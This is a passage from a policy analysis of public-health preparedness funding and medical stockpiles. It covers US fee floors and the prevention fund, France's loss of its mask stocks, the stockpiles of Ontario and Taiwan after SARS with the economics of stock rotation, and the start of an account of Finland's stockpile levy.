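If Congress cut the FDA's funding below the floor, it would save some tax money, but the fees would go back to the companies, not to the treasury. Reviewers would lose their jobs and new drugs would wait longer for review. Drug companies and patient groups, which both have influence in Congress, would complain.

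The drug triggers have held in that the FDA has collected the fees every year, but they have been less successful at keeping a balance between public and private money. Fees now cover nearly half of the agency's budget and around two-thirds of its work on human drugs. A floor prevents ordinary funding from falling below its old level but does not make that funding grow with the fees. The FDA's ordinary appropriation has also risen far above the inflation-adjusted 1997 figure, so Congress could now cut it deeply without setting off the first trigger.

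The second trigger protected drug review but took some resources from the FDA's other work. GAO reported in 2002 that drug review was taking a growing share of the agency's resources while other activities lost staff. The FDA had to fund both pay rises and the spending floor from a limited budget, and inspections had no such floor.

A 2002 law allowed the FDA to charge medical device makers fees on similar terms, but Congress then voted less money for device review than the law required. In 2005, with the fees about to lapse, Congress relaxed the spending requirement. This was probably the sensible choice, since ending the fees would have punished the reviewers and the companies for a decision that neither had made. It also means that a floor for preparedness money holds only if the legislature is willing to let the penalty take effect.

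For a fund financed from general revenue, a milder rule might work better than a full stop. The law could require the budget office to publish ordinary and protected funding side by side each year, and a separate recorded vote before ordinary funding falls. That would make supplanting visible, though it would not prevent it. The increases of 2024 and 2026 drew little notice outside public health circles.

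### Why repeal failed

The fund has lost nearly half its money but survived every attempt to abolish it. The House voted to repeal it in April 2011, but the Senate did not. A broader bill against the Affordable Care Act passed both chambers of the 2015–2016 Congress, but President Obama vetoed it and the House failed to override the veto. In May 2017 the House passed another such bill, which would have ended the fund from fiscal 2019, but the effort failed in the Senate. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that abolishing the fund would save $8.8 billion over ten years.

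The fund survived partly because, as with BioShield, its opponents rather than its supporters had to win votes, and they needed the House, the Senate and the president at the same time. An annually funded programme with such determined opponents could have disappeared in a single budget negotiation. Most of the repeal bills also targeted the whole health insurance law, so the fund benefited from the defence of far larger programmes.

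Supplanting also protected the fund. By 2015 the fund provided about an eighth of CDC's budget, including all of a block grant that goes to every state. CBPP argued that if the fund were abolished, spending limits would force appropriators to cut something else to replace the money. Joe Pitts, who chaired the House health subcommittee, had called it "a slush fund", a charge that carried less weight once Congress was choosing the recipients. In September 2023, 111 health organisations wrote to the Senate health committee opposing further cuts, on the ground that the fund now provided more than a tenth of CDC's budget. If the fund had paid only for new programmes, as its founders hoped, it would have added more to public health but been easier to abolish.

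Cutting the fund to offset other spending met much less resistance than trying to repeal it. Repeal would have taken money from existing programmes and given opponents of the health law a political win. An offset reduced a future increase and helped to pay for something popular, such as doctors' fees or children's insurance. Democrats and Republicans both voted for the laws that made these cuts, and President Obama signed the two largest.

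The Trump administration proposed eliminating the fund in fiscal 2026. Congress refused and gave CDC all of that year's increase. The administration has tried again for 2027. CDC's budget table lists zero from the fund in that request, as does a report by NACCHO, the association of local health departments.

Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by mid-November 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee had released all its draft bills, and the government was running on a temporary law due to expire on 11 December, according to NACo's *Senate Appropriations Committee releases all twelve appropriations bills* (2026). The fund's $1.525 billion for the year, less sequestration, had still become available on 1 October because the 2010 law, as amended, already provided for it, and only another law can take it back.

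## France's emergency health agency and its mask stockpile

In 2007 France created an agency solely for health emergencies, the Établissement de préparation et de réponse aux urgences sanitaires (EPRUS). Unlike the American prevention fund, which guaranteed a sum of money for existing agencies to spend, EPRUS had no guaranteed level of funding. Its staff of about 30 bought and stored drugs, vaccines and masks, and managed a medical reserve of some 2,000 health professionals, most of them retired, whom the health minister could call up in a crisis.

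### Two funders and a cap

France began stockpiling after the American anthrax letters of 2001, and its plans became far more ambitious when H5N1 bird flu spread in 2005. At first the health ministry ran the stocks itself, with too few staff and little expertise in storage. *L'Établissement de préparation et de réponse aux urgences sanitaires (EPRUS)* (Delattre, 2015), a report for the Senate's finance committee, puts the budget for 2002 to 2006 at nearly €830 million. The public health insurance system provided 93% of it.

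Senators objected that protecting the population in a health crisis is a basic duty of the state. The law that created EPRUS therefore split the cost of the stockpile between the state and the insurers, and capped the insurers' share at half. The insurers paid nothing towards the medical reserve.

The cap protected the insurers' money but made the stockpile more vulnerable to state cuts. If the state provides €20 million for stocks, the insurers can add up to €20 million, for a maximum of €40 million. If the state then cuts its contribution by €10 million, the maximum falls by €20 million. Officials applied the cap over three-year periods, which could delay the effect. The law set no minimum for either funder, so France could reduce the agency's funding every year without breaking a commitment.

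### How a leftover balance hid the cuts

The table gives Delattre's figures in millions of euros. The balance is cash that EPRUS carried over from earlier years. All the 2015 figures except the stock value are forecasts.

| Year | State | Health insurance | Total subsidy | Balance at year end | Value of stock at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 106.0 | 175.0 | 281.0 | 0 | |
| 2008 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 115.4 | 237.8 | |
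| 2009 | 452.9 | 338.3 | 791.2 | 565.6 | 947 |
| 2010 | 0.3 | −46.3 | −46.0 | 143.3 | 992 |
| 2011 | 18.1 | 41.2 | 59.3 | 91.1 | 761 |
| 2012 | 21.8 | 20.0 | 41.8 | 88.2 | 684 |
| 2013 | 15.2 | 32.2 | 47.4 | 63.5 | 548 |
| 2014 | 16.2 | 22.2 | 38.4 | 61.5 | 472 |
| 2015 | 10.5 | 15.3 | 25.8 | 42.1 | 416 (March) |

The 2009 surge paid for vaccines and masks against H1N1 swine flu. In January 2010 the government cancelled €378 million of vaccine orders, which left EPRUS with a lot of unspent cash. The negative figure for 2010 matches a €46.3 million refund to the insurers, who had paid more than their half.

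For the next five years EPRUS funded part of its spending from this cash. From 2011 to 2014 the state and the insurers paid in €187 million while the balance fell by €82 million, so about 30% of the agency's spending came from cash it already held. In 2015 it planned to spend €42.2 million and receive a subsidy of €25.8 million. The subsidy had fallen by 56% since 2011, but the agency's budget had fallen by only 43%.

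A leftover balance makes a subsidy easier to cut because the agency can keep paying its bills at first. By the time the cash runs out, the lower subsidy has become the norm, and the agency has to ask for an increase just to maintain its spending. EPRUS was close to that point in 2015. It expected its balance to fall to €11.5 million by the end of 2016, the minimum it needed for safety. EPRUS and the ministry also estimated that products for the stockpile would cost €33 million a year from 2016 to 2018, more than the whole 2015 subsidy.

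Delattre thought it reasonable for EPRUS to use up its balance while the government was trying to reduce its deficit. He had a point, since unspent cash does not protect anyone. But the value of the stock halved between 2010 and 2014, so EPRUS was not replacing what expired even with the balance to draw on.

### The backlash after swine flu

The vaccine orders did lasting damage to the case for preparedness. France paid manufacturers €48 million in compensation for the cancelled doses, and critics accused the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, of wasting money on a mild disease. Francis Delon, the government's top official for national security planning at the time of the orders, told a National Assembly inquiry that later ministers concluded that doing too little was politically safer than doing too much (Borowczyk and Ciotti, 2020, *L'impact, la gestion et les conséquences dans toutes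 ses dimensions de l'épidémie*). Didier Houssin, who headed the ministry's health directorate in 2009, told the inquiry he believed the criticism had played a major part in weakening French preparedness.

Houssin had helped to run the vaccine campaign, so he had reason to blame its critics, but the record of planning broadly supports him. France held pandemic exercises in 2005, 2006, 2008, 2009 and 2013, and then no more before COVID-19. It last updated its pandemic flu plan in 2011. The terrorist attacks of 2015 also explain part of this, because they took up much of the security planners' attention.

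In 2016 Benoît Vallet, Houssin's second successor, warned twice that France had no money set aside for the extra costs of a health emergency. The government rejected his proposal for a reserve fund paid for by health insurance. It also rejected a much smaller €4 million version, on the grounds that other budgets already covered most emergencies.

### Only the minister could order

EPRUS could not buy anything on its own initiative. Each year the health minister sent it a purchasing programme, but under its agreement with the state, this programme did not authorise any orders. The agency needed a separate written instruction for every purchase, from the minister or someone acting for the minister. The insurers held half the seats on its board but took little part in running the agency.

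There are good reasons for a minister to control a national stockpile. But if ministry officials decided not to replace something, the specialists who managed the stock could neither buy it themselves nor formally propose buying it. Delattre recommended giving the agency at least the right to make proposals.

The arrangement also depended on ministers paying attention. Bachelot's chief of staff said he received regular reports on the masks and passed them on to her. Agnès Buzyn, the minister from 2017 to early 2020, told the inquiry that nobody had alerted her to any problem with the stocks, although her office held a weekly health security meeting with the agencies. In practice, the health directorate was using a power that the law gave the minister.

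### The merger of 2016

In 2016 France merged EPRUS with two larger bodies, a disease surveillance institute with 392 staff and a health education institute with 127. The new agency, Santé publique France, was supposed to cover everything from detecting a threat to responding to it. Delattre supported the merger but reported a legitimate fear that EPRUS would be lost in the larger organisation, and he recommended keeping its emergency work partly independent.

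Borowczyk and Ciotti conclude that the merger diluted the agency's logistical skills among hundreds of researchers. In March 2020 the government had to set up a separate unit of 20 to 50 people to find suppliers and organise transport and distribution. But the agency's own emergency team was as large in 2019 as at the merger, with 34 people, after falling to 27 in 2017. A team of that size might have struggled to distribute billions of masks even without the merger.

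The merger also came too late to explain most of the missing masks for health workers, as the stock figures show.

### Where the masks went

France had planned to stockpile a billion surgical masks and a billion FFP2 masks. Surgical masks mainly stop the wearer from infecting others, and the government planned to give a box of 50 to every patient in a pandemic that infected 25% to 30% of the population. FFP2 masks, the European counterpart of the American N95, also protect the wearer, and the government intended them for health workers and others at high risk.

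The figures below, from Borowczyk and Ciotti, are in millions of masks at the end of each year. The surgical column excludes expired masks and those that officials had declared substandard.

| Year | FFP2 | Surgical |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 483 | 730 |
| 2013 | 380 | 730 |
| 2014 | 308 | 758 |
| 2015 | 75 | 734 |
| 2016 | 0.7 | 754 |
| 2017 | 0.7 | 754 |
| 2018 | 0.04 | 122 |
| 2019 | 0 | 97 |

*Santé publique : pour un nouveau départ* (Deroche, Jomier and Vermeillet, 2020), from a parallel Senate inquiry, puts the FFP2 stock at 700 million in 2011, although the Senate's full report gives that figure for 2010. More than 99% of those masks were gone by 2016. The two stocks disappeared for different reasons.

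FFP2 masks expired after about five years, and France stopped buying new ones. Officials cited two documents to justify this. In 2011 the government's public health advisers narrowed the range of people who needed FFP2 masks, partly because few people had worn them during the swine flu pandemic. Health services had returned 132 million of the 180 million they received. In 2013 the national security secretariat issued guidance leaving employers to decide whether to stock masks for their own staff. The health ministry inferred that hospitals, clinics and doctors should now buy their own.

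Both inquiries reject this reading. The 2011 advice still recommended that the state keep FFP2 masks. Delon, who ran the secretariat when it wrote the 2013 guidance, said it was never meant for health workers, but his immediate successor read it as the ministry did. The guidance was ambiguous, but the ministry handled its own interpretation badly. In effect, it replaced a state stock with a duty to hold stocks, which had no legal force. It did not make sure that everyone concerned knew about the duty or check whether they complied. The public hospitals' federation knew of the guidance, but representatives of private hospitals, care-home doctors, laboratories and pharmacists all told the Assembly inquiry they had never heard of it.

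Money probably mattered as well, and the guidance gave officials a reason to give up a stock they could no longer afford. Under a 2005 contract, the state paid 35 cents for an FFP2 mask. At that price, replacing a fifth of a stock of 700 million masks every year would have cost about €49 million, more than the entire subsidy to EPRUS in any year from 2012 to 2015.

The end of regular orders also weakened French production. In 2005 the government persuaded the manufacturer Bacou-Dalloz to build up capacity for 180 million FFP2 masks a year at Plaintel in Brittany, because China might stop exporting masks in a pandemic. Regular state orders later ended, and the plant closed in 2018. Xavier Bertrand, the minister behind the deal, argued that the company should have found other customers, as another French manufacturer did.

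### The tests and the decision of 2018

Surgical masks cost only about 3 cents each, so expense is a weaker explanation for their disappearance. The problems began with the masks' quality. Most of the stock dated from 2003 to 2006 and had no expiry date. In 2014 a new European standard added a limit on bacterial contamination, and officials decided to test 613 million old masks against it. Finding a laboratory and moving the stock to a new central warehouse took time, but the Sénat's report also identifies long delays that nobody could explain. The results came only in September 2018.

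The masks failed the tests, mainly on bacterial filtration and breathability. Masks already had to meet requirements for both before 2014, so the new standard prompted the tests but does not fully explain the failure. The agency advised treating all 613 million as unusable, which left 99 million good masks, including 63 million that would expire in 2019.

On 30 October 2018 Jérôme Salomon, the head of the health directorate, ordered the agency to destroy the old masks. He asked it to buy 50 million new ones, and another 50 million if it could save enough on a vaccine contract. In 2019 the directorate and the agency settled on a target of 100 million, a tenth of the previous target. Deroche and colleagues trace the 2020 mask shortage directly to the 2018 decision.

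Salomon argued in his defence that keeping a huge stock in a warehouse until it expired was poor management. He wanted a small buffer stock and the ability to order more at short notice. Several earlier reports had recommended this approach for some products, and it would have avoided throwing away hundreds of millions of masks at once. Marisol Touraine, the minister until 2017, said she had considered and rejected it.

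The plan depended on suppliers that France had not secured. In 2019 the directorate asked French manufacturers how many masks they could supply in an emergency, and only one company replied. The state placed no mask orders between October 2018 and January 2020 that might have kept a factory ready. France had also struggled to secure other products. A first tender to reserve production of pandemic flu vaccine failed in 2014. In 2019, one of the two makers of antiviral drugs on the French market cancelled a large order, and the other rejected the idea of reserved capacity.

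Officials and senators also disagree about what the experts had advised. A group led by the infectious disease specialist Jean-Paul Stahl had called for a high stock, "probably" about a billion surgical masks, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Pénurie de masques*. Deroche and colleagues conclude from internal emails that the agency agreed, at Salomon's request, to have the published text refer to a "need" instead of a "stock". Stahl told the Assembly inquiry that his group had estimated a need and left the size of the stock to logistics specialists, because it had wrongly assumed that factories would keep producing. But François Bourdillon, the agency's director, had understood the advice to mean a stock. He recommended about a billion masks in a letter of September 2018, according to a hearing record of the Assemblée nationale.

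Buzyn did not know about this exchange. Salomon said the failed tests were very bad news but did not amount to an alert. Buzyn assumed that the directorate and the agency agreed, because neither had asked her to decide.

In September 2019 an accidental fire at a chemical plant in Rouen, near the incinerator, interrupted the destruction of the old masks, and 362 million remained. By July 2020 officials had cleared 108 million of them for non-medical use.

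### €27 million or €450 million

In early 2020, French health workers, like those in the United States, ran short of masks that their government had once stockpiled. Deroche and colleagues calculate that rebuilding the surgical mask stock to a billion in October 2018 would have cost €27 million, compared with €450 million during the crisis. Both figures are consistent with buying the 900 million masks missing in 2018, at 3 cents each before the crisis and 50 cents during it. The estimates depend heavily on the price per mask, for which Borowczyk and Ciotti give a range of figures, some before tax.

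| When France bought | Price per surgical mask | Cost of 900 million |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | 3 cents | €27 million |
| Mid-March 2020, the peak | 75 cents | €675 million |
| April 2020 | 50 cents | €450 million |
| June 2020 | 20 cents | €180 million |
| September 2020 | 6 to 10 cents | €54 million to €90 million |
| Average of all orders to October 2020 | 39 cents | €350 million |

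The senators' figure is therefore a fair estimate for the worst months. It may even be too low, because the early prices exclude transport, and the airlift from China added about 10 cents a mask.

At the rate the state distributed masks that spring, a billion would have lasted from mid-March until about early July, so France could have waited for prices to fall. The state was rationing masks, however, and people would probably have used them faster if it had not been. A billion masks would not have covered the whole epidemic, since France ordered 3.6 billion surgical masks by October.

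A bigger doubt is whether a larger order would have arrived in time. The last of the 100 million masks that the agency did order after the 2018 decision arrived only in early 2020. An order nine times as large might still have been incomplete when the virus reached Europe, particularly as French factories were making 3.5 million masks a week.

The €27 million also excludes storage, destruction and replacement. If masks last five years, keeping a billion in date means buying 200 million a year for €6 million. Sharma and colleagues cite a 20% chance per decade of another such pandemic, or about 2.2% a year. A 2.2% chance of saving €450 million is worth about €10 million a year. The stock would therefore pay for itself through lower prices alone if storage and disposal cost less than about €4 million a year, without counting any infections the masks prevented.

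The same calculation is less favourable for FFP2 masks, on which France lost much more money. It ordered about a billion during the crisis for €1.6 billion, or roughly €1.50 each. At that price, the missing 700 million would have cost about €1 billion. But a 2.2% chance of saving €1 billion is worth only €23 million a year, less than half the €49 million needed to keep the stock in date. Hospitals could have reduced the waste by using the older masks in ordinary care. Otherwise, the FFP2 stock can be justified only by the protection it gives nurses and doctors, which is why the government bought it.

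### Changes in funding and supply

France rebuilt its supplies quickly once the money was available. The agency's regular allocation from health insurance for 2020 was €151 million, and from March the insurers added €4.8 billion. By June the state had ordered 3.9 billion masks of all kinds for €2.8 billion. The government also helped French manufacturers expand, aiming to raise output to 100 million masks a week by December 2020. Borowczyk and Ciotti judged the supply arrangements for that autumn's second wave satisfactory.

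The 2017 budget had already ended the shared funding, with its 50% cap, by making the state the only funder of Santé publique France. The social security budget for 2020, which predated the pandemic, then moved the whole cost to health insurance. Bourdillon had lobbied for this second change because he believed the insurers would protect the agency better than the state had. Éric Ciotti, who drafted the Assembly inquiry's findings, thought that with this change the state was retreating from one of its basic duties. Parliament votes on the social security budget every year, so changing the payer did not give the stockpile any money beyond the next twelve months.

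Ciotti wanted to undo much of the 2016 merger. He proposed a separate operator for the stockpile, under a junior minister for crisis preparedness, and a permanent minimum of a billion surgical masks, with hospitals using the older ones before they expired. The Sénat's report asked for regular quality tests. Neither proposal would prevent a later government from quietly lowering the target again. Ciotti also proposed an annual parliamentary debate on the size and condition of the stocks, which might make that harder. In 2015 Delattre had reported that the state was no longer replacing some expiring stocks, including FFP2 masks for health workers, because employers were now responsible for them. But he published only the stockpile's total value in euros because he considered its make-up sensitive, so readers could not see how many masks were left or how fast they were running out.

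## Ontario and Taiwan: two stockpiles built after SARS

SARS killed 44 people in Ontario in 2003. Taiwan had 346 probable cases, and authorities sealed off a large Taipei hospital with patients and staff inside. Masks ran short, and one Ontario legislator later recalled that her workplace got its N95s from Home Depot. Both governments then built stockpiles of protective equipment. When COVID-19 arrived in January 2020, Ontario's stockpile had no usable N95 masks, while Taiwan's had about 1.9 million.

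### Ontario buys 55 million masks

After SARS, Ontario set up an independent commission led by the judge Archie Campbell. One of its main recommendations was the precautionary principle, which holds that reasonable efforts to reduce a risk should not wait for scientific certainty. Applied to masks, this favours giving health workers N95s while scientists are still debating whether a new virus spreads through the air.

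Under Ontario's first pandemic plan, in 2004, hospitals, care homes and doctors were to keep four weeks of supplies, and the health ministry would keep another four weeks' worth as a last resort. Together these would cover the eight weeks that a first wave of pandemic flu was expected to last.

Ontario's health ministry spent about C$83 million on outbreak preparedness in the 2006/07 financial year, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's 2007 audit, *Outbreak Preparedness and Management*. The ministry had nearly completed a C$73 million stockpile of antiviral drugs and had more than 60% of the other supplies it wanted. However, it had a limited number of N95 respirators, and the government had not yet approved money for more.

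That money soon came. In March 2008, ministry officials told the legislature that they were acquiring 55 million N95s and expected to have over 60% by the end of the month, according to the Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *2007 Annual Report, Auditor General* (2008). A 2009 follow-up audit by the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, also titled *Outbreak Preparedness and Management*, found that the ministry had almost everything on its list, including N95s.

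The officials also told the committee that 55 million N95s equalled ten years of normal use. Ron Sapsford, the ministry's top civil servant, wanted to circulate part of the stock through hospitals so that it would be continually renewed, "as opposed to simply sticking it in storerooms", but the ministry had not worked out how.

### A budget for storage only

In 2007 the ministry had signed a three-year contract worth almost C$14 million to store the equipment in four places. Ten years later it was still paying more than C$3 million a year for storage. Its budget did not cover managing the stock, and nobody was monitoring expiry dates or planning to use the masks before they expired.

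The provincial auditor reported this publicly in 2017. By then more than 80% of the stockpile's 26,000 pallets had expired, and the ministry had begun destroying them without buying replacements. It had started a review in 2016 to find ways of using the stock before it expired, but never finished it. In 2019 the government made the stockpile's purchasing part of a wider plan to centralise public procurement. The health minister later told an inquiry into care homes that this had delayed restocking.

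The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *COVID-19 Personal Protective Equipment Supply* (2021) lists the ministry's stock on 22 January 2020, five days before the province confirmed its first case. The targets date from 2006/07. The expired column includes items more than five years old that had no expiry date.

| Item | Target | Usable | Expired |
|---|---|---|---|
| N95 masks | 55,000,000 | 0 | 3,509,794 |
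| Surgical-type masks | 94,000,000 | 0 | 6,471,322 |
| Gloves | 42,000,000 | 500 | 4,653,000 |
| Gowns, aprons and coveralls | 25,000,000 | 39,603 | 2,159,453 |
| Face shields and goggles | 13,000,000 | 0 | 320,738 |

Most of the N95s were already gone from the warehouses. The ministry had destroyed some, and others may have gone to health workers during the 2009 H1N1 pandemic.

Some of the expired masks might still have worked. Global News reported that when the American CDC tested stockpiled masks in 2017, many models performed well years after their expiry dates. Ontario destroyed nearly 1.6 million of its old N95s. It gave out about 164,000, but only for checking which model fitted a worker's face.

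A full stockpile would have made a large difference. Ontario obtained about 29 million N95s from all sources between the start of the pandemic and the end of 2020, just over half of the 55 million it had once planned to keep. Health workers would probably have used more N95s if the masks had been easier to get. But the worst shortage came in the first months, when orders arrived slowly. The health ministry ordered C$689 million of equipment through its main purchasing channel from March to June 2020, and only 15% of it by value had arrived by the end of June.

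### The stocks nobody checked

Under the other half of Ontario's plan, each hospital, care home and doctor was supposed to keep a four-week supply. This was a recommendation with no legal force, and the ministry never checked whether they followed it, even though early surveys had shown that many did not. In January 2007, 80% of local public health units reported that more than half of the care homes in their area lacked a four-week supply, and 60% reported the same of hospitals.

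In 2013 the ministry raised the recommended amounts to eight weeks of flu-season use for clinics and home care, and 32 weeks for places with inpatients. It still did not monitor how much they held. France's health ministry made a similar mistake that year when it assumed hospitals and doctors would stock their own masks.

Between 5 February and 18 March 2020, health care providers and others sent the ministry 1,674 requests for equipment from a stockpile that had almost nothing available. One care home wrote on 5 March that its supplier had delivered nothing for two months. It received equipment from the province a month later. It was 27 March before the health minister ordered providers to report what equipment they had. At first, 94% of hospitals and 55% of care homes sent the required information.

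### Canada's federal stockpile

A province that runs short can ask for help from Canada's National Emergency Strategic Stockpile. The federal Auditor General reported in 2021 that the Public Health Agency of Canada already had long-standing problems managing this stockpile when the pandemic began. Internal audits had raised some of these problems about ten years earlier. The agency also had no clear rationale for how much equipment it kept.

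In early February 2020 the federal government sent 16 tonnes of protective equipment from this stockpile to China, which was short of it. The decision was generous but looked worse a month later. The federal Auditor General still credited the agency with adapting quickly once the crisis began, for example by buying in bulk for the whole country. By the end of the year Ottawa had given Ontario nearly 340 million items, about a third of everything the province received.

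### Taiwan's legal duty

Article 20 of Taiwan's Communicable Disease Control Act requires public authorities and medical institutions to keep adequate supplies of drugs, equipment and protective gear. The article also requires the central health authority to write rules on storing, moving and reporting these supplies, on handling items close to expiry, and on inspections. Switzerland, by contrast, places its main stockpiling duty on private firms.

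Officials at Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control described the system in a 2017 article in the journal *Health Security*, "Stockpile Model of Personal Protective Equipment in Taiwan". The central government, local governments and medical institutions each keep a stock. The minimum level is meant to cover the surge in demand early in a pandemic, until factories can produce more.

Taiwan also had trouble with expiring masks and rising storage fees, so in 2011 its CDC began regularly replacing the oldest items in the central stock with the same number of new ones. It sells the older items before they expire, through a shared online purchasing system, to local health authorities, hospitals and other institutions, which use them in ordinary work or in an outbreak. The sales recover part of what the central government spends on replacements.

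In January 2020 Taiwan's government had about 44 million surgical masks and 1.9 million N95s, according to a March 2020 article by Wang, Ng and Brook in *JAMA*. That was a modest stock for 23.6 million people. Ontario had more expired N95s than Taiwan had usable ones, despite its smaller population of about 15 million.

Taiwan's stock was far too small to supply the general public. The government banned mask exports on 24 January and took control of factory output. From 6 February it rationed masks through pharmacies, which checked each buyer's insurance card and sold two masks per person per week. At that rate, 44 million masks would have lasted the whole population less than a week. Taiwanese factories were making about 1.9 million a day, or 13 million a week.

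Taiwan's government paid for new production lines, and machine-tool companies sent engineers to help assemble them. Output passed 15 million masks a day by May, and in June the government allowed exports again. The stockpile kept hospitals from running out of masks while production grew, as its planners had intended.

### How rotation saves money

Stock rotation means using the oldest masks in ordinary care and replacing them with new ones, so the total stays the same.

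1. The government sets a minimum, such as 18 million masks.
2. Hospitals order some of the masks they need for everyday work from the stockpile.
3. The warehouse sends them the oldest masks, which still have enough time left before they expire.
4. The hospitals pay for the masks, and the stockpile's managers buy the same number of new ones.
5. In an outbreak, the managers release masks faster than they can replace them.

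Suppose N95s cost C$1 each and last five years, and a province's hospitals use 5 million a year. The province keeps 18 million in reserve. If it stores them until they expire, it must replace a fifth of them, or 3.6 million, every year. If it instead sends them to hospitals six months before they expire, it must replace 4 million a year, but hospitals use all of the old ones.

| Each year | Left to expire | Rotated |
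|---|---|---|
| New masks bought for the stockpile | 3.6 million | 4 million |
| Masks hospitals buy elsewhere | 5 million | 1 million |
| Masks destroyed unused | 3.6 million | 0 |
| Total spending on masks | C$8.6 million | C$5 million |

The province still has to pay for the first 18 million masks and the warehouse. But rotation keeps the masks in date without adding to the yearly bill for masks, because hospitals would have bought 5 million anyway. It saves the C$3.6 million worth of masks that would otherwise be thrown away, plus a small disposal cost.

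Rotation can keep only a limited stock fresh, roughly hospitals' yearly use multiplied by the number of years masks can stay in the warehouse. Ontario's 55 million N95s were ten years of normal use, which implies use of about 5.5 million a year. If the masks lasted five years, even perfect rotation could have kept only about 25 million fresh. The other 30 million would have needed a permanent budget to replace about 6 million unused masks a year.

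Ontario's target of 55 million masks was itself a problem. A stockpile of 25 million rotated masks would have cost much less to maintain and nearly matched the number of N95s the province obtained in 2020. The case for 55 million rests on the possibility of a longer or more severe pandemic, and a government that wants to insure against one has to budget for the waste.

### Other explanations for the difference

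Taiwan had more reminders of the danger than Ontario. In 2013 it found the first human case of H7N9 bird flu outside mainland China, and in 2015 MERS, a coronavirus related to SARS, caused a large outbreak in nearby South Korea. Hundreds of thousands of Taiwanese also lived or worked on the mainland, so officials had good reason to expect the next virus to reach Taiwan early. A worried government is more likely to pass a law on stocks and to enforce it, so the effect of the law is hard to separate from that of the worry. But Taiwan began rotating its stock in 2011, before either event. Ontario also had a reminder when H1N1 arrived in 2009, just as the province was completing its stockpile, and it still did not fund replacements.

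Ontario and Taiwan both have public insurance that covers nearly everyone, so purchasing may matter more than insurance in explaining the difference between their stockpiles. Ontario's hospitals bought supplies through private buying groups, while British Columbia, Alberta and Saskatchewan already had central purchasing when the pandemic began. Comparing Ontario's stocks with those provinces' would test this more fairly than comparing them with Taiwan's, because the provinces share a country and a similar level of risk.

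Taiwan's mask industry helps to explain how it ended rationing within months. Ontario could not have done the same quickly because it imported most of its masks. Local factories also make it easier to replace old stock, but they do not explain why Taiwan's stockpiled masks were in date and Ontario's were not, because Ontario had been able to buy tens of millions of N95s on the world market before 2010.

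Some of the best evidence comes from within Ontario, where hospitals made 2.6% of the early requests to the provincial stockpile, while family doctors and other primary care providers made 63%. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario attributes this to hospitals having kept local stocks and regular suppliers. These suppliers also rationed masks according to past purchases, which favoured steady buyers. Hospitals and doctors' offices had the same government, distance from China and lack of local factories, so none of these can explain the gap. However, the percentages exaggerate the gap because there are many more doctors' offices than hospitals.

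Taiwan's law, its rotation system and its fear of the next virus all helped it, so two cases cannot show how much each contributed to its advantage. Taiwan also kept the virus largely under control in 2020, so its hospitals never had to rely on the stockpile through a large wave. Ontario's failure is much easier to explain. Its masks had a limited life and nobody had money to replace them, so they would have expired under any health system.

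### Ontario's second stockpile

After COVID-19, Ontario had plenty of money, recent experience of a disaster and local mask factories. It still could not make rotation work.

Ontario bought about C$2.7 billion of protective equipment between March 2020 and March 2022. Over the four years to March 2025, it wrote off C$1.4 billion of stock, including some other supplies such as test kits and ventilation equipment, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Supply Ontario* (2025). Some of the waste was unavoidable because officials had bought whatever they could find in an emergency. CP24 reported that the early write-offs included masks that users had to assemble.

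The later waste came from five-year contracts that Ontario signed with local manufacturers in 2020 and 2021 to reduce its dependence on imports. Supply Ontario, the agency that took over the stockpile in 2023, had to honour them.

| Financial year 2024/25 | Bought | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| N95 masks | 25 million | 5.5 million |
| Surgical masks | 188 million | 39 million |

At that rate of use, Ontario could keep at most about 25 million N95s fresh through rotation, and it was buying that many every year. The auditors estimate that 96 million N95s and 376 million surgical masks, worth about C$126 million, will expire by March 2031 unless demand rises.

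Ontario's contracts might be reasonable insurance at C$126 million over six years if they keep factories open. France's FFP2 factory in Brittany closed after regular state orders ended. But when Ontario signed the contracts, it did not seriously consider that demand might fall, and many health care organisations now want a more protective type of surgical mask than some of the contracts supply. Paying a factory to keep spare capacity might protect Ontario just as well without producing masks that are later burned.

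Hospitals could use much more of the stock, but they took only 3% of what Supply Ontario distributed in 2024/25, even though it was free. About 90% of them get their equipment through one private buying organisation, and many have long contracts. They also have their own rules for approving products, and some want deliveries on ward-ready carts. Supply Ontario offers a single model of N95, so a hospital that switches to it must first check that it fits each worker. In 2008 the ministry avoided this problem by buying the models that hospitals already used.

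Timing is another obstacle. Supply Ontario usually ships products with at least 90 days left before they expire, and needs a client's consent to send anything closer to expiry. Several hospitals and care homes said they would need about six months' notice to use up masks that were close to expiring. In 2024/25 the agency passed on 2.6 million items that were close to expiring, while 225 million expired. Because it charges nothing for its products, it cannot discount older stock.

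Supply Ontario accepted all the auditors' recommendations in December 2025 and agreed to set up a working group with hospitals. It had already cut its warehouses from 23 to 10 and was moving everything to one logistics company. A separate follow-up by the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario (2025) found little or no progress on consistent inventory policies. The last of the large mask contracts was due to end in April 2026, after which the province could buy amounts closer to what it uses.

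It would need to know what hospitals and care homes already have. In 2021 the health ministry agreed that its pandemic plan would require them to hold minimum stocks, and the government promised to keep collecting figures on supplies after the pandemic. By 2025 Supply Ontario no longer collected these figures regularly and did not know how much equipment its clients had.

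## Finland's stockpile levy and Switzerland's compulsory stocks

Ontario filled its warehouses twice but never found a lasting way to replace supplies as they expired. Finland and Switzerland have kept emergency stocks for much longer. Both built their systems to prepare for war and blockade, and neither relies on the yearly budget to pay for the stocks. In Finland, buyers of fuel and electricity pay a small fee into a stockpile fund. In Switzerland, importers hold the stocks and recover the cost through charges on the goods they sell.

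### A fund outside the Finnish budget

Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency manages the National Emergency Supply Fund, which pays for backup systems, planning, and stocks of fuel, grain, medical supplies and other essentials. The agency's *Annual Review and Sustainability Report 2025* traces the institution back to an economic defence board of the 1950s and, in spirit, to wartime economy committees of the 1920s. The fund's modern legal basis was a 1992 act, which a new law replaced in April 2026.

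The money comes mainly from the strategic stockpile fee, a dedicated levy that the tax authority collects with the excise duties on energy. The fee, which is legally a tax, originally covered only liquid fuels. Finland extended it to electricity, coal and natural gas in 1997. Before the 2026 reform, drivers paid 0.68 cents on a litre of petrol and 0.35 cents on a litre of diesel, and electricity users paid 0.013 cents per kilowatt-hour. The National Emergency Supply Agency's *Finances* puts the fee at about 0.5% of the retail price, too little for most people to notice.

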